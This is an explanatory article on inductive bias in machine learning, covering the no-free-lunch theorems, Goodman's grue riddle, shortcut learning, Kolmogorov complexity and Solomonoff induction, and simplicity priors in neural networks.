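# How machine learners choose which features to generalise from, and how inductive bias limits gerrymandered patterns

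## Many rules fit the same examples

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with the correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "cow" or a scan with a diagnosis. A learning algorithm, or learner, looks for a rule that gives the right answers on these examples, called the training data. People then apply the rule to inputs that were not in the training data, and extending it to them is called generalisation.

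Many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different answers on new cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination. When a learner returns one rule rather than another that fits equally well, something besides the data has made the difference. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. The term "bias" is neutral here, and saying that a network prefers a rule means only that training tends to end with that rule.

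Choosing between rules is largely a matter of choosing between features. A feature is a property computed from the input that a learner can use to predict the answer. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's outline is a feature, and so is the amount of green in the lower half.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

The problem appears even in very small cases. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each of the eight as tasty or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

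Suppose the taster tries six of the eight bowls and all six are bad. Each bowl rules out half of the rules still standing, and after six bowls 4 of the 256 remain. Say that the two untasted bowls are both hot and bright, and that one of them reeks. The four surviving rules then look like this:

| Surviving rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | bad | bad |
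| Hot, bright, reeking bowls are tasty | bad | tasty |
| Hot, bright bowls without a smell are tasty | tasty | bad |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | tasty | tasty |

Two of the rules predict that the odourless bowl is tasty and two predict that it is bad. They are also split two to two on the reeking bowl. None of the four is especially strange. A cook might say, for example, that all hot, bright bowls are tasty.

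More data does not remove the difficulty unless it covers every possible input. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 possible inputs, and after a learner has seen the labels for 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) still fit. There are vastly more possible photographs, and no training set comes close to covering them.

Restricting the candidate rules removes this ambiguity. A learner that considers only rules using at most one feature has eight candidates: everything is tasty, nothing is tasty, and a pair of opposite rules for each feature ("hot bowls are tasty", "cold bowls are tasty"). Six bad bowls eliminate all of these except "nothing is tasty", so the learner predicts that the untried bowls are bad too. This bias lets the learner generalise but also prevents it from learning some rules that may be true, such as "all hot, bright bowls are tasty", however many bowls it tries.

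### No free lunch

The even split in the table is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. After seeing the six bowls, a learner must choose one of the four ways to label the other two. If each of the four is equally likely to be true, the learner gets both bowls right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its expected error is one half. The same is true of a careful statistician, someone tossing a coin, and a learner that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, in which every learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% over all problems with two possible answers.

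The theorem's average, taken over all problems, gives every possible rule equal weight, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows its effect on a series of emeralds that may each be green or blue. If every sequence of colours is equally probable at the start, then after 99 green emeralds the probability that the hundredth is green is still one half. Giving all sequences equal weight is the same as treating each colour as an independent toss of a fair coin. The theorem therefore assumes that past cases carry no information about future ones, so nothing can be learned from examples.

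Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and denies that he ever meant it to describe the world. He concludes that a learner's performance depends on how well its bias is aligned with the problems it meets. His favourite illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Both hold back part of the data and score several methods on it, but cross-validation, the standard practice, keeps the best method, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Weighted by performance, anti-cross-validation wins on as many possible target rules as it loses on. Nobody, including Wolpert, would use it, but in his view any formal reason for refusing has to rest on an assumption about which problems the world contains.

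Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, who has given no reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all, let alone equal ones. They also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user picks. The bias is then explicit in the user's choice, and one can ask whether the method does as well as possible given that choice. They keep a weaker claim from the theorems that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This version is worth remembering because it drops the strange claim that all learners are equal but still rules out a learner without a bias.

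Goldblum and colleagues tested the uniform average against real data. If the labels in real datasets were random, no program could store them in much less space than a plain list takes. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections well below that size, and so rejected the hypothesis of random labels with very high confidence. Real problems therefore have structure, and they argue that networks tend to favour the same kind of structure. This is good evidence against treating all labellings as equally likely, but weaker evidence about which structured rule a given learner will choose. For example, "no bowl is tasty" and "all hot, bright bowls are tasty" are both orderly rules, but they disagree about hot, bright bowls.

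### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point decades earlier without counting rules. His example, from 1953 lectures that appear in Goodman (1983), *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, uses an invented colour word. For some future time *t*, a thing is **grue** if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue, because the word sorts things by both their colour and when they are first examined.

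Every emerald examined so far has been green. Since all those inspections took place before *t*, every emerald examined so far has also been grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes that each record of a green emerald has a parallel record of a grue one, so if one only counts instances, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the hypotheses conflict, because the first emerald examined after *t* should be green under one and blue under the other. And *t* could be any date, so there are endlessly many words like "grue". "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote, objecting that earlier accounts of induction called for extending past regularities without specifying which ones.

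He called a predicate projectible if one can properly extend it from observed to unobserved cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Almost everyone agrees with that verdict, and the hard part is to say what justifies it. (Goodman himself appealed to the words people have used for past predictions.)

Neth illustrates the riddle with a calculation about two emeralds, each green or blue. He calculates the probability that the second is green, given that the first is green, under three different ideas of what it means to have no opinion beforehand.

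| What receives equal probability at the start | Chance that the second is green, given a green first |
|---|---|
| Each of the four colour sequences | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 1/3 |

In the last row, "before *t*" means "first", so both emeralds are grue only if the first is green and the second blue. That sequence has probability 1/3. Two green emeralds make one grue and one not, as do two blue emeralds, so these two sequences split another third and get 1/6 each. After a green first emerald, the second is therefore twice as likely to be blue as green. All three starting assumptions seem neutral, but depending on which one we choose, the same observation makes green more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect.

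### Cows and pastures

"All emeralds are grue" is an extreme case of a gerrymandered pattern, a rule that fits the observed cases but arbitrarily divides the unobserved ones. The name comes from electoral districts with contorted borders. Image classifiers often fail in new conditions, but most of the failures that researchers report look nothing like grue.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases. Most photographs of cows also show grass, and networks trained on them misclassify a cow on a beach. A network may also describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the answer in training but not in the new conditions that matter, while the animal's body is the core feature because it predicts the answer in both.

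A bias against gerrymandered rules like grue does not protect against shortcuts, and may make them worse. Both kinds of rule fit the data and then go wrong, but the shortcut "grass means cow" is short, uses an ordinary, projectible word and contains no arbitrary date. It will work for most new photographs, because cows are usually photographed in fields, and fails only when a cow is photographed somewhere else. A learner with a strong preference for simple rules would reject grue, but the same preference could lead it to adopt the grass rule, since detecting a patch of green takes less computation than detecting the shape of an animal.

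Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends partly on what the learned rule is for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". A grass detector would be useful to someone looking for good grazing land.

Learners use some shortcuts because they predict the training labels better than the core feature does, not because of inductive bias. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information missing from the picture, so any learner that maximises accuracy on those pictures has to use the ink. Inductive bias determines which feature a learner uses when the core feature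 and the shortcut fit the data about equally well.

### What a test can separate

Engineers usually test a learner by setting aside a random part of the data, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the held-out part. This catches overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on fresh ones from the same source. It does not catch the pasture rule, because the held-out photographs come from the same collection. Their cows stand on grass as often as those in the training photographs, so the grass detector passes. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) makes this point about cows, and contrasts this success with failure on pictures of cows indoors. Trying more designs does not help much either. As *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes, engineers choose between designs by their scores on data from that same source, and those scores don't show how a design will behave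 on data from elsewhere.

An out-of-distribution test uses cases drawn differently from the training data. To tell competing rules apart, it needs cases on which they give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with training pictures of stars, always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, always at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels. Held-out pictures with the same layout cannot separate these rules. A star at the top left separates shape from location, because it is a star under the shape rule but a moon under the location rule. A simple three-layer network did very well on the held-out pictures but fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify by location.

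That test worked because its designers had thought of location. If the network had counted white pixels instead, it would have passed, because the stars were still larger than the moons wherever they appeared. Only pictures with varied sizes would have exposed this rule, and somebody has to think of size before making such pictures. An out-of-distribution test separates the rules its designer thought of, but not other rules that agree on the test cases.

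D'Amour and colleagues found signs of the same limit in full-scale networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. On held-out photographs they performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread suggests that networks trained in the same way had learned different rules, though the lower mean could simply reflect harder pictures. A copy's score on one kind of distortion was also a poor guide to its score on another, since the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. Fifty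 networks are too few to rule out any relation, but a good score on one kind of distortion is not a good reason to skip testing on others.

Photographs of cows on beaches can be collected now, but this method can't separate grue from green until *t*, because the two rules differ only on emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

### Where a preference comes from

When several rules fit the data, a learner may keep returning the same one partly because of its architecture, the fixed layout of its computation. The network that learned the location of stars and moons was fully connected, so every pixel had its own adjustable weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that this design would have prevented the location shortcut.

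Another is the training procedure, which includes the starting weights, the order of the examples, the size of the adjustments and the moment at which training stops. D'Amour and colleagues show its effect in a model of an epidemic with only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by small repeated adjustments, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting began, even though nothing in the case counts favoured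 that value.

A preference may also come from earlier data. Engineers often train a network on a very large, broad collection first (pretraining), then on a smaller, targeted set (fine-tuning). By the time fine-tuning starts, the network already computes some features and not others. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 networks that had been pretrained on a much larger image collection, and these averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. The pretrained networks were also considerably larger, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the earlier data from that of the architecture. Pretraining also did not fully determine which rule the networks learned. All 30 started fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, yet their scores on photographs with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, more than twice the figure for the 50 smaller networks.

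## Green and grue emeralds, and the preference for short descriptions

The obvious complaint about "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. "Green" describes how a thing looks, while nobody can apply "grue" without a calendar, so a learner could apparently avoid the problem by leaving dates out of its basic vocabulary. Goodman's reply uses a second invented word. A thing is **bleen** if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is green and nobody examines it before *t*. The four words fit together like this:

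| | Someone examines it before *t* | Nobody examines it before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

English speakers start from green and blue and use the date to work out which things are grue. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", and had no words for green and blue, would need the date to define "green". For them, a thing would be green if it is grue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody examines it before *t*. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker began with.

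The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Richard Swinburne favoured date-free words anyway. They gave priority to qualitative predicates, which people can apply without knowing how a thing is related to any particular time, place or object. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this policy is both too strict and too lax. It excludes "born in France", which names a place, although a random sample is a good way to estimate how many members of a group were born there. It also allows predicates that lead to bad predictions. One could be built by describing each emerald in the sample so exactly that no other stone fits, joining the descriptions with "or", and adding "or is blue" at the end. Every emerald in the sample satisfies this predicate, which contains no date, and extending it to the other emeralds implies that they are blue. A machine learner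 does much the same if it memorises its training examples and guesses arbitrarily about everything else.

### Entrenched words and inherited similarity

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, in past predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he recommended keeping the one with the better entrenched predicate. People have long used "green" to make predictions, but they have almost never used "grue" that way outside philosophy.

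The main objection is that this record describes people's habits, not emeralds. A community that had always spoken of grue things would reach the opposite verdict by the same rule. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that nobody knows how to count past uses. It is unclear, for example, whether an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day should outweigh one that physicists at CERN spent twenty years preparing. Even a clear count can favour the wrong theory. An old theory with many ad hoc corrections is better entrenched than a new one that is simple and accurate, yet scientists choose the new one.

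W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, appealed to biology instead. Humans are born with a sense of which things resemble one another, and two green stones look more alike to us than a green one and a blue one. Animals whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing, so the sense we inherited should suit the world fairly well. Unlike entrenchment, this explanation gives a causal reason for our preferences to match the things we make predictions about.

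Natural selection has also operated only before *t*, so an animal that sorted berries by grueness would so far have eaten the same berries as one that sorted them by greenness, and survived just as well. The reply that a brain with a colour sense and a calendar would be harder to build than one with only a colour sense appeals to simplicity, and the meaning of "simple" is in dispute. Thorn and Schurz describe a creature that perceives things as grue and bleen. They think that letting such a creature's starting point decide which properties to project is an unwelcome form of relativism. They direct this objection at a different theory, but it is a problem for Quine too. Innate similarity also accounts for only some of people's successful predictions. Physicists, for example, make excellent predictions about quarks, a concept nobody is born with.

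### Simplicity in bits

Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the obvious answer to the riddle is that the grue hypothesis is needlessly complicated. He then gives Goodman's response that "simple" and "complicated" depend on the language. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of simplicity that seemed to avoid this problem, because it is defined in terms of computers rather than anyone's vocabulary.

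The **Kolmogorov complexity** of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. If U is the computer, p a program and ℓ(p) its length in bits, the complexity of a string of symbols x is

K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) for which U(p) = x.

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A million random digits usually have no program much shorter than the digits. There are few short programs, so few strings can be simple. At most one string in about 524,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. No program can calculate this complexity for every string, but file compressors give an upper limit.

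Solomonoff turned this measure into a starting point for prediction. Suppose the universal computer runs a program written by tossing a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance of tossing a particular three-bit program is 1/8, and each additional bit halves it, so a program of length ℓ has probability 2^−ℓ. The **Solomonoff prior** of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) explains that short programs contribute most of this probability, so the prior is roughly 2^−K(x). It is a simplicity prior, which gives higher initial probability to rules with shorter descriptions.

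Another way to build the same predictor is to start with every hypothesis that a computer could use to generate data, and weight each one by about 2^−K. After every observation, each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and then all the weights are rescaled. This is Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence.

### A date that costs twenty bits

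Suppose that "all emeralds are grue" takes 20 more bits to write down than "all emeralds are green" because it must include the date. Twenty bits is a reasonable estimate, since it is enough to pick out one day from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, or nearly 2,900 years of days. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, the green hypothesis needs the extra 20 bits instead.

| Basic words of the language | Odds of green to grue at the start | After 1,000 green emeralds before *t* | After one green emerald first examined after *t* |
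|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | only green survives |
| Grue and bleen | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1 to 1,048,576 | only green survives |

The green and grue hypotheses both predicted every one of the thousand emeralds with certainty, so Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by one and leaves their ratio unchanged. The emeralds do count against other hypotheses, such as "all emeralds are blue", but a learner's confidence in green over grue comes entirely from the prior, however much evidence it collects before *t*.

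In Hutter's 2009 version of the riddle, the hypothesis is that emeralds turn blue after 2020. That hypothesis has since failed, but its failure is not evidence for or against the version with 2030.

Odds of a million to one are also less decisive than they sound, because they compare green with a single grue rule. The grue rules, one for each of the 1,048,576 days, together weigh as much as the green rule. A learner with only these rules would start with even odds that newly examined emeralds will be blue from some day in the next 2,900 years, though the chance for any particular day would be about one in two million. In practice, a grue rule also has to state that the colour changes, and each bit needed to say so halves the grue rules' combined weight. Ten more bits would reduce the chance of any change to about one in a thousand.

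Some dates also have shorter descriptions than others. A program can specify the millionth emerald very briefly, but it needs more space to specify an arbitrary seven-digit number. Hutter notes that Solomonoff's predictor can therefore do poorly at steps with short descriptions, because it always assigns some probability to a surprise there. This seems strange for emeralds, since nobody thinks the millionth one is especially likely to be blue.

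### What a new language can change

The table suggests that moving from words to computers has not removed the problem. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity point to the **invariance theorem**, which limits how much the choice of computer can matter. For any two universal computers P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses a program that makes P behave like Q. Putting this program in front of any program for Q gives a combined program that runs on P, so the shortest description of anything is longer on P than on Q by at most the fixed length of the added program. The same argument works with P and Q swapped. For emeralds, the added program amounts to a small dictionary that defines "green" and "blue" once in terms of "grue" and "bleen".

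Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we choose the two computers first and then look at increasingly long strings, the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero. But if we start with a particular string, we can choose computers that disagree about its complexity by as much as we like. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that for any hypothesis that is simple in one formal language, someone can design another language in which it is not. The difference between green and grue is only about 20 bits, roughly the length of the dictionary, so the theorem allows either to be simpler.

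A bad choice of language still does only limited damage over a long run. Suppose a learner loses −log₂ q bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability q. A learner that starts out favouring grue gives a green emerald after *t* a probability of about one in a million, so it loses about 20 bits when that emerald appears. It then drops the grue rule and loses nothing more from the mistake. Sterkenburg proves more generally that the total loss of a learner that combines many hypotheses is at most the true hypothesis's loss plus −log₂ of that hypothesis's initial weight. Twenty bits is a small loss over a million emeralds, but the bound doesn't help someone who bet everything on the first one after *t*.

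Aaronson concludes that grue is a "small-*n* effect", which matters less and less as learning problems get larger. He compares this to using a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function for 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. A sensible programmer would use that function to define multiplication once and then forget about it. He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, not just in vocabulary. For example, someone who could not solve differential equations would see Newton's mechanics as a huge table of numbers, no more elegant than the ancient astronomers' circles upon circles.

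The size of the constant helps to separate grue from worse kinds of gerrymandering. One worse predicate lists every emerald in the sample and ends with "or is blue". If each description takes 30 bits, a list of 100 emeralds takes 3,000 bits, which reduces the predicate's weight by a factor of 2³⁰⁰⁰. A 20-bit dictionary can't offset that. The list would be short only in a language that already had those hundred descriptions built in, and translating that language into ours would take about 3,000 bits. A preference for short descriptions therefore excludes rules with many arbitrary exceptions in any language reasonably close to ours, but it excludes a rule with a single arbitrary cut, like grue, only if the learner happens to start with the right words.

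### The case for a universal prior

Hutter regards Solomonoff's theory as a promising universal solution to the problem of induction, and thinks it overcomes the grue puzzle, among others. His best evidence is a convergence theorem. If any computable process generates the data, even one with random elements, the predictor's probabilities rapidly approach the true ones. This holds for every universal computer, including one built around grue. But a long-run guarantee doesn't settle what to expect of the next emerald, and Hutter admits that his arguments probably won't yet convince other scientists. He calls identifying "natural" universal computers the most important and probably the hardest open problem in this area. Seventeen years later, Sterkenburg writes that the choice of computer is still widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

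Goldblum and colleagues offer empirical support by compressing the labels of real data, including both photographs and tables. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding technique can store the correct label in about −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. If the network gives the correct yes/no label a probability of 0.9, that label takes about 0.15 bits, against one bit in a plain list. The file also has to include a description of the network, but the description's size doesn't grow with the number of examples, so with enough examples the file is smaller than the list. Goldblum and colleagues also arranged tables about subjects such as airline delays as if they were pictures, and networks designed for vision still predicted the labels well. They take this as evidence that very different kinds of real data share a simple structure.

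They connect short descriptions with generalisation through a standard inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the length of the rule's description in bits (in a code where no program is the beginning of another) and n is the number of examples. There are few short rules, so it would take a large coincidence for one of them to fit many examples by luck. For example, a rule of 1,000 bits that fits 50,000 examples perfectly has, with 99% confidence, an error of at most 8.35% on new cases.

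Adding 20 bits to that rule raises the limit only to 8.44%. This illustrates Aaronson's small-*n* effect and explains why engineers can usually ignore the choice of language. But the inequality assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, an assumption Aaronson considers the most serious drawback of this kind of theory. Emeralds first examined after *t* do not come from the same source as those examined before it. Green and grue are both always right for emeralds examined before *t*, and the guarantee applies to both. Compressibility has the same limitation as evidence, because a long record of green emeralds compresses just as well when written as a record of grue ones.

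### Every predictor has a code

Sterkenburg raises a more basic problem than the choice of computer: every predictor has a simplicity bias in some code. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability q gets a description of about −log₂ q bits, so likely outcomes have short descriptions. A learner that expects blue emeralds after *t* therefore also prefers short descriptions, in a code that matches its expectations. Saying that a learner has a simplicity bias is uninformative unless we know the code.

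Sterkenburg also denies that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The convergence theorem requires every computable hypothesis to start with some weight, so that the true one isn't excluded, but it doesn't require simpler hypotheses to start with more. He compares the result to telling people to include as many hypotheses as possible, and questions whether so much math was needed to arrive at that advice.

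The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that predicts a string of zeros and ones, we can construct a string that it fails to learn. At each step we run the program and write down the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, or either symbol if they are tied. The string follows a definite rule, since we produced it mechanically, but the program's predictions never settle on the right answers. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because no computer can run it. Researchers sometimes describe practical methods as approximations to it, but Sterkenburg points out that any working predictor counts as an approximation if we are free to choose the universal computer.

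This objection is convincing against using simplicity as a justification that works for all data, but much weaker against using it to describe a particular learner. Once we fix a code, such as an ordinary file compressor, we can test whether a learner favours rules that are short in that code. Sterkenburg agrees that such findings about neural networks are interesting, but he regards them as a starting point. They leave open which kinds of data the preference suits.

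### Limits on what instruments can measure

Scorzato tries to rule out grue-based languages by appealing to measurement. In an extreme version of the language problem, a physicist can combine all the laws of a theory into one enormous quantity Ξ and write the theory as Ξ = 0, which makes every theory equally short. To prevent this, Scorzato lets a theory treat as basic only those quantities that someone can measure directly. The margin of error of a single direct measurement has no gaps (in mathematical terms, it is convex). A thermometer can give 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading is never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

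Suppose someone first examines a green emerald very close to *t*, with a clock too inaccurate to tell whether *t* has passed. In terms of colour and time, the result is one unbroken region, with the stone green and the time somewhere around *t*. In terms of grue and bleen, the region splits in two, because the stone is grue if the time was before *t* and bleen if it was after. A grue speaker can close the gap by claiming less precision, which makes the theory less accurate, or by proposing new physics and an instrument that detects grueness directly, which adds assumptions. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, where equivalent formulations must allow the same measurements with the same precision. By this standard, the grue theory is longer even if its supporters choose the language.

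Scorzato acknowledges that having no gaps is not enough. Someone could state a crude law in measurable terms and add a long list of exceptions, so the definition must also take into account the length of the assumptions. He emphasises that he is describing how scientists choose theories, not claiming that the shorter theory is more likely to be true. That limit is reasonable, because everything we know about what instruments can measure comes from observations before *t*. His proposal explains why "green" and "grue" are not equivalent for us, but it can't guarantee the colour of the next emerald.

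The idea applies quite directly to machine learners, whose inputs serve as direct measurements. A network that receives only the pixels of a photograph cannot learn grue, because a stone first examined before *t* and one first examined after *t* can produce identical pictures. It can still learn arbitrary rules about combinations of pixels.

### Gerrymandered properties in random samples

Thorn and Schurz trace the problem with grue to the relation between a property and the sample. Under their ideal conditions for induction, the sample is random and the objects' own properties don't depend on which objects are sampled. Suppose that 80% of emeralds are green and the rest are blue, and that we examine a large random sample before *t* and leave the others until later. About 80% of the stones in each group will be green. Examined stones are grue if they are green, and the others are grue if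 they are blue, so about 80% of the sample will be grue but only about 20% of the rest. For nearly every sample we might have drawn, projecting greenness would therefore succeed and projecting grueness would fail.

By this test, many strange properties are harmless. One example is the property a stone has if it weighs 3 to 4 grams, weighs 7 to 9 grams, or comes from Colombia. If 30% of a random sample of 1,000 stones have this property, the share among the remaining stones is usually within three percentage points of that. The property's boundary is arbitrary, but it doesn't coincide with the boundary between the stones we have examined and those we haven't. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, also holds that the problem with projecting grue is not that grue is a bad predicate.

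The argument is weakest in assuming ideal conditions, because nobody can check them for objects they haven't examined. Thorn and Schurz claim only that we can reasonably reject grue if we reasonably believe our conditions are close to ideal. Training data often fail the random sampling condition. For example, photographs of cows on grass are not a random sample of all the places where cows stand.

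Thorn and Schurz also argue that natural properties are a more reliable basis for induction when the sample is small. One likely reason is that members of a natural kind tend to resemble one another. If all emeralds have the same colour, looking at one is enough to find out which. But in a mixed collection where half the items are green, a random sample of four will be all green or contain no green items about one time in eight, and generalising from either sample to the whole collection would be badly wrong.

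## Small logic functions, and what networks prefer before and during training

A preference for short descriptions excludes rules with many arbitrary exceptions, but it isn't obvious that neural networks have one. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, and the connections between units carry adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so they could in principle store every example without picking up any regularity. One traditional explanation of why they still generalise was that the range of patterns they can fit, called their capacity, is limited in practice. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this explanation by giving networks data with no regularity to learn.

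### Memorising random labels

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. In one version of the training data, they replaced every label with a class picked at random, then trained standard image networks on it with the same settings they used for the true labels. One of these networks, a small version of the Inception classifier with about 1.6 million weights, learned to match the label on every training picture with either set of labels. On new pictures, it was right 85.75% of the time after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

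Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, Inception reached 95.20% accuracy on random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task.

The experiment suggests that such a network could also fit a mix of true labels for its training pictures and random labels for a second set of pictures. Some settings of its weights would therefore get every training picture right and nearly every picture in the second set wrong. These settings compute gerrymandered rules. A network trained only on the true labels could end up with one of them, and limited capacity can't explain why it doesn't.

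Engineers often try to prevent memorisation, for example by cropping the pictures at random or shrinking all the weights slightly at each update (weight decay). These steps don't explain much of why networks generalise either, since Inception scored 89.05% on new pictures with both and 85.75% with neither. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such measures can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

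So networks have an inductive bias towards rules that work on new photographs, but the experiment doesn't show what kind of bias it is. Photographs are poorly suited to finding out, because nobody can list all the rules that fit them.

### What a network computes before training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a problem small enough for such a list to make sense. A Boolean function takes a row of bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit. Their functions took seven bits, which is like the oatmeal problem with seven yes/no features instead of three. Seven bits give 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

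If the inputs are listed in numerical order, each function's outputs form a string of 128 bits. "Always 0" gives all zeros, and "copy the first bit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. A function chosen by tossing a coin for each input usually gives a string with no pattern.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which many file compressors use. It reads a string from left to right and looks for pieces that have already appeared. A repetitive string needs few new pieces and gets a low score. The score depends on the order of the inputs, since "copy the first bit" would look like noise if they were shuffled. This is a small version of the language problem with grue, though Mingard and colleagues say other complexity measures give similar results.

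They then drew all the weights of a network at random, checked which function it computed without training it, and repeated this 10⁸ times. The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and was large enough to compute any of the 2¹²⁸ functions. The **prior over functions**, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

If every function were equally likely, a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Real networks are very far from this. Their priors roughly obey an upper limit,

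P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that don't depend on which function it is. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of 2ᵃ. The formula doesn't say that every simple function is common, only that no complex function can be.

This happens partly because many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function. For example, if the last unit has a large enough fixed offset, the network gives the same answer to every input, whatever its other weights are. The network can compute a function without any pattern only if many weights have suitable values at once.

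### Why the preference has to be steep

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, a random network could still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are far more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The chance that a random network computes *some* function of complexity K is the number of such functions multiplied by the probability of each.

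The table compares complexity 100 with complexity 20 under three idealised priors.

| Probability of a single function | Chance of complexity 100, relative to complexity 20 |
|---|---|
| The same for every function | 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴ times as high |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.8K) | 2¹⁶, or 65,536 times as high |
| Proportional to 2^(−K) | equal |

In the middle row, each function of complexity 20 is 2⁶⁴ times as likely as each function of complexity 100, but the network will still almost always compute a complex function because there are so many more of them. The prior must fall about as fast as 2^(−K) to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity K increases.

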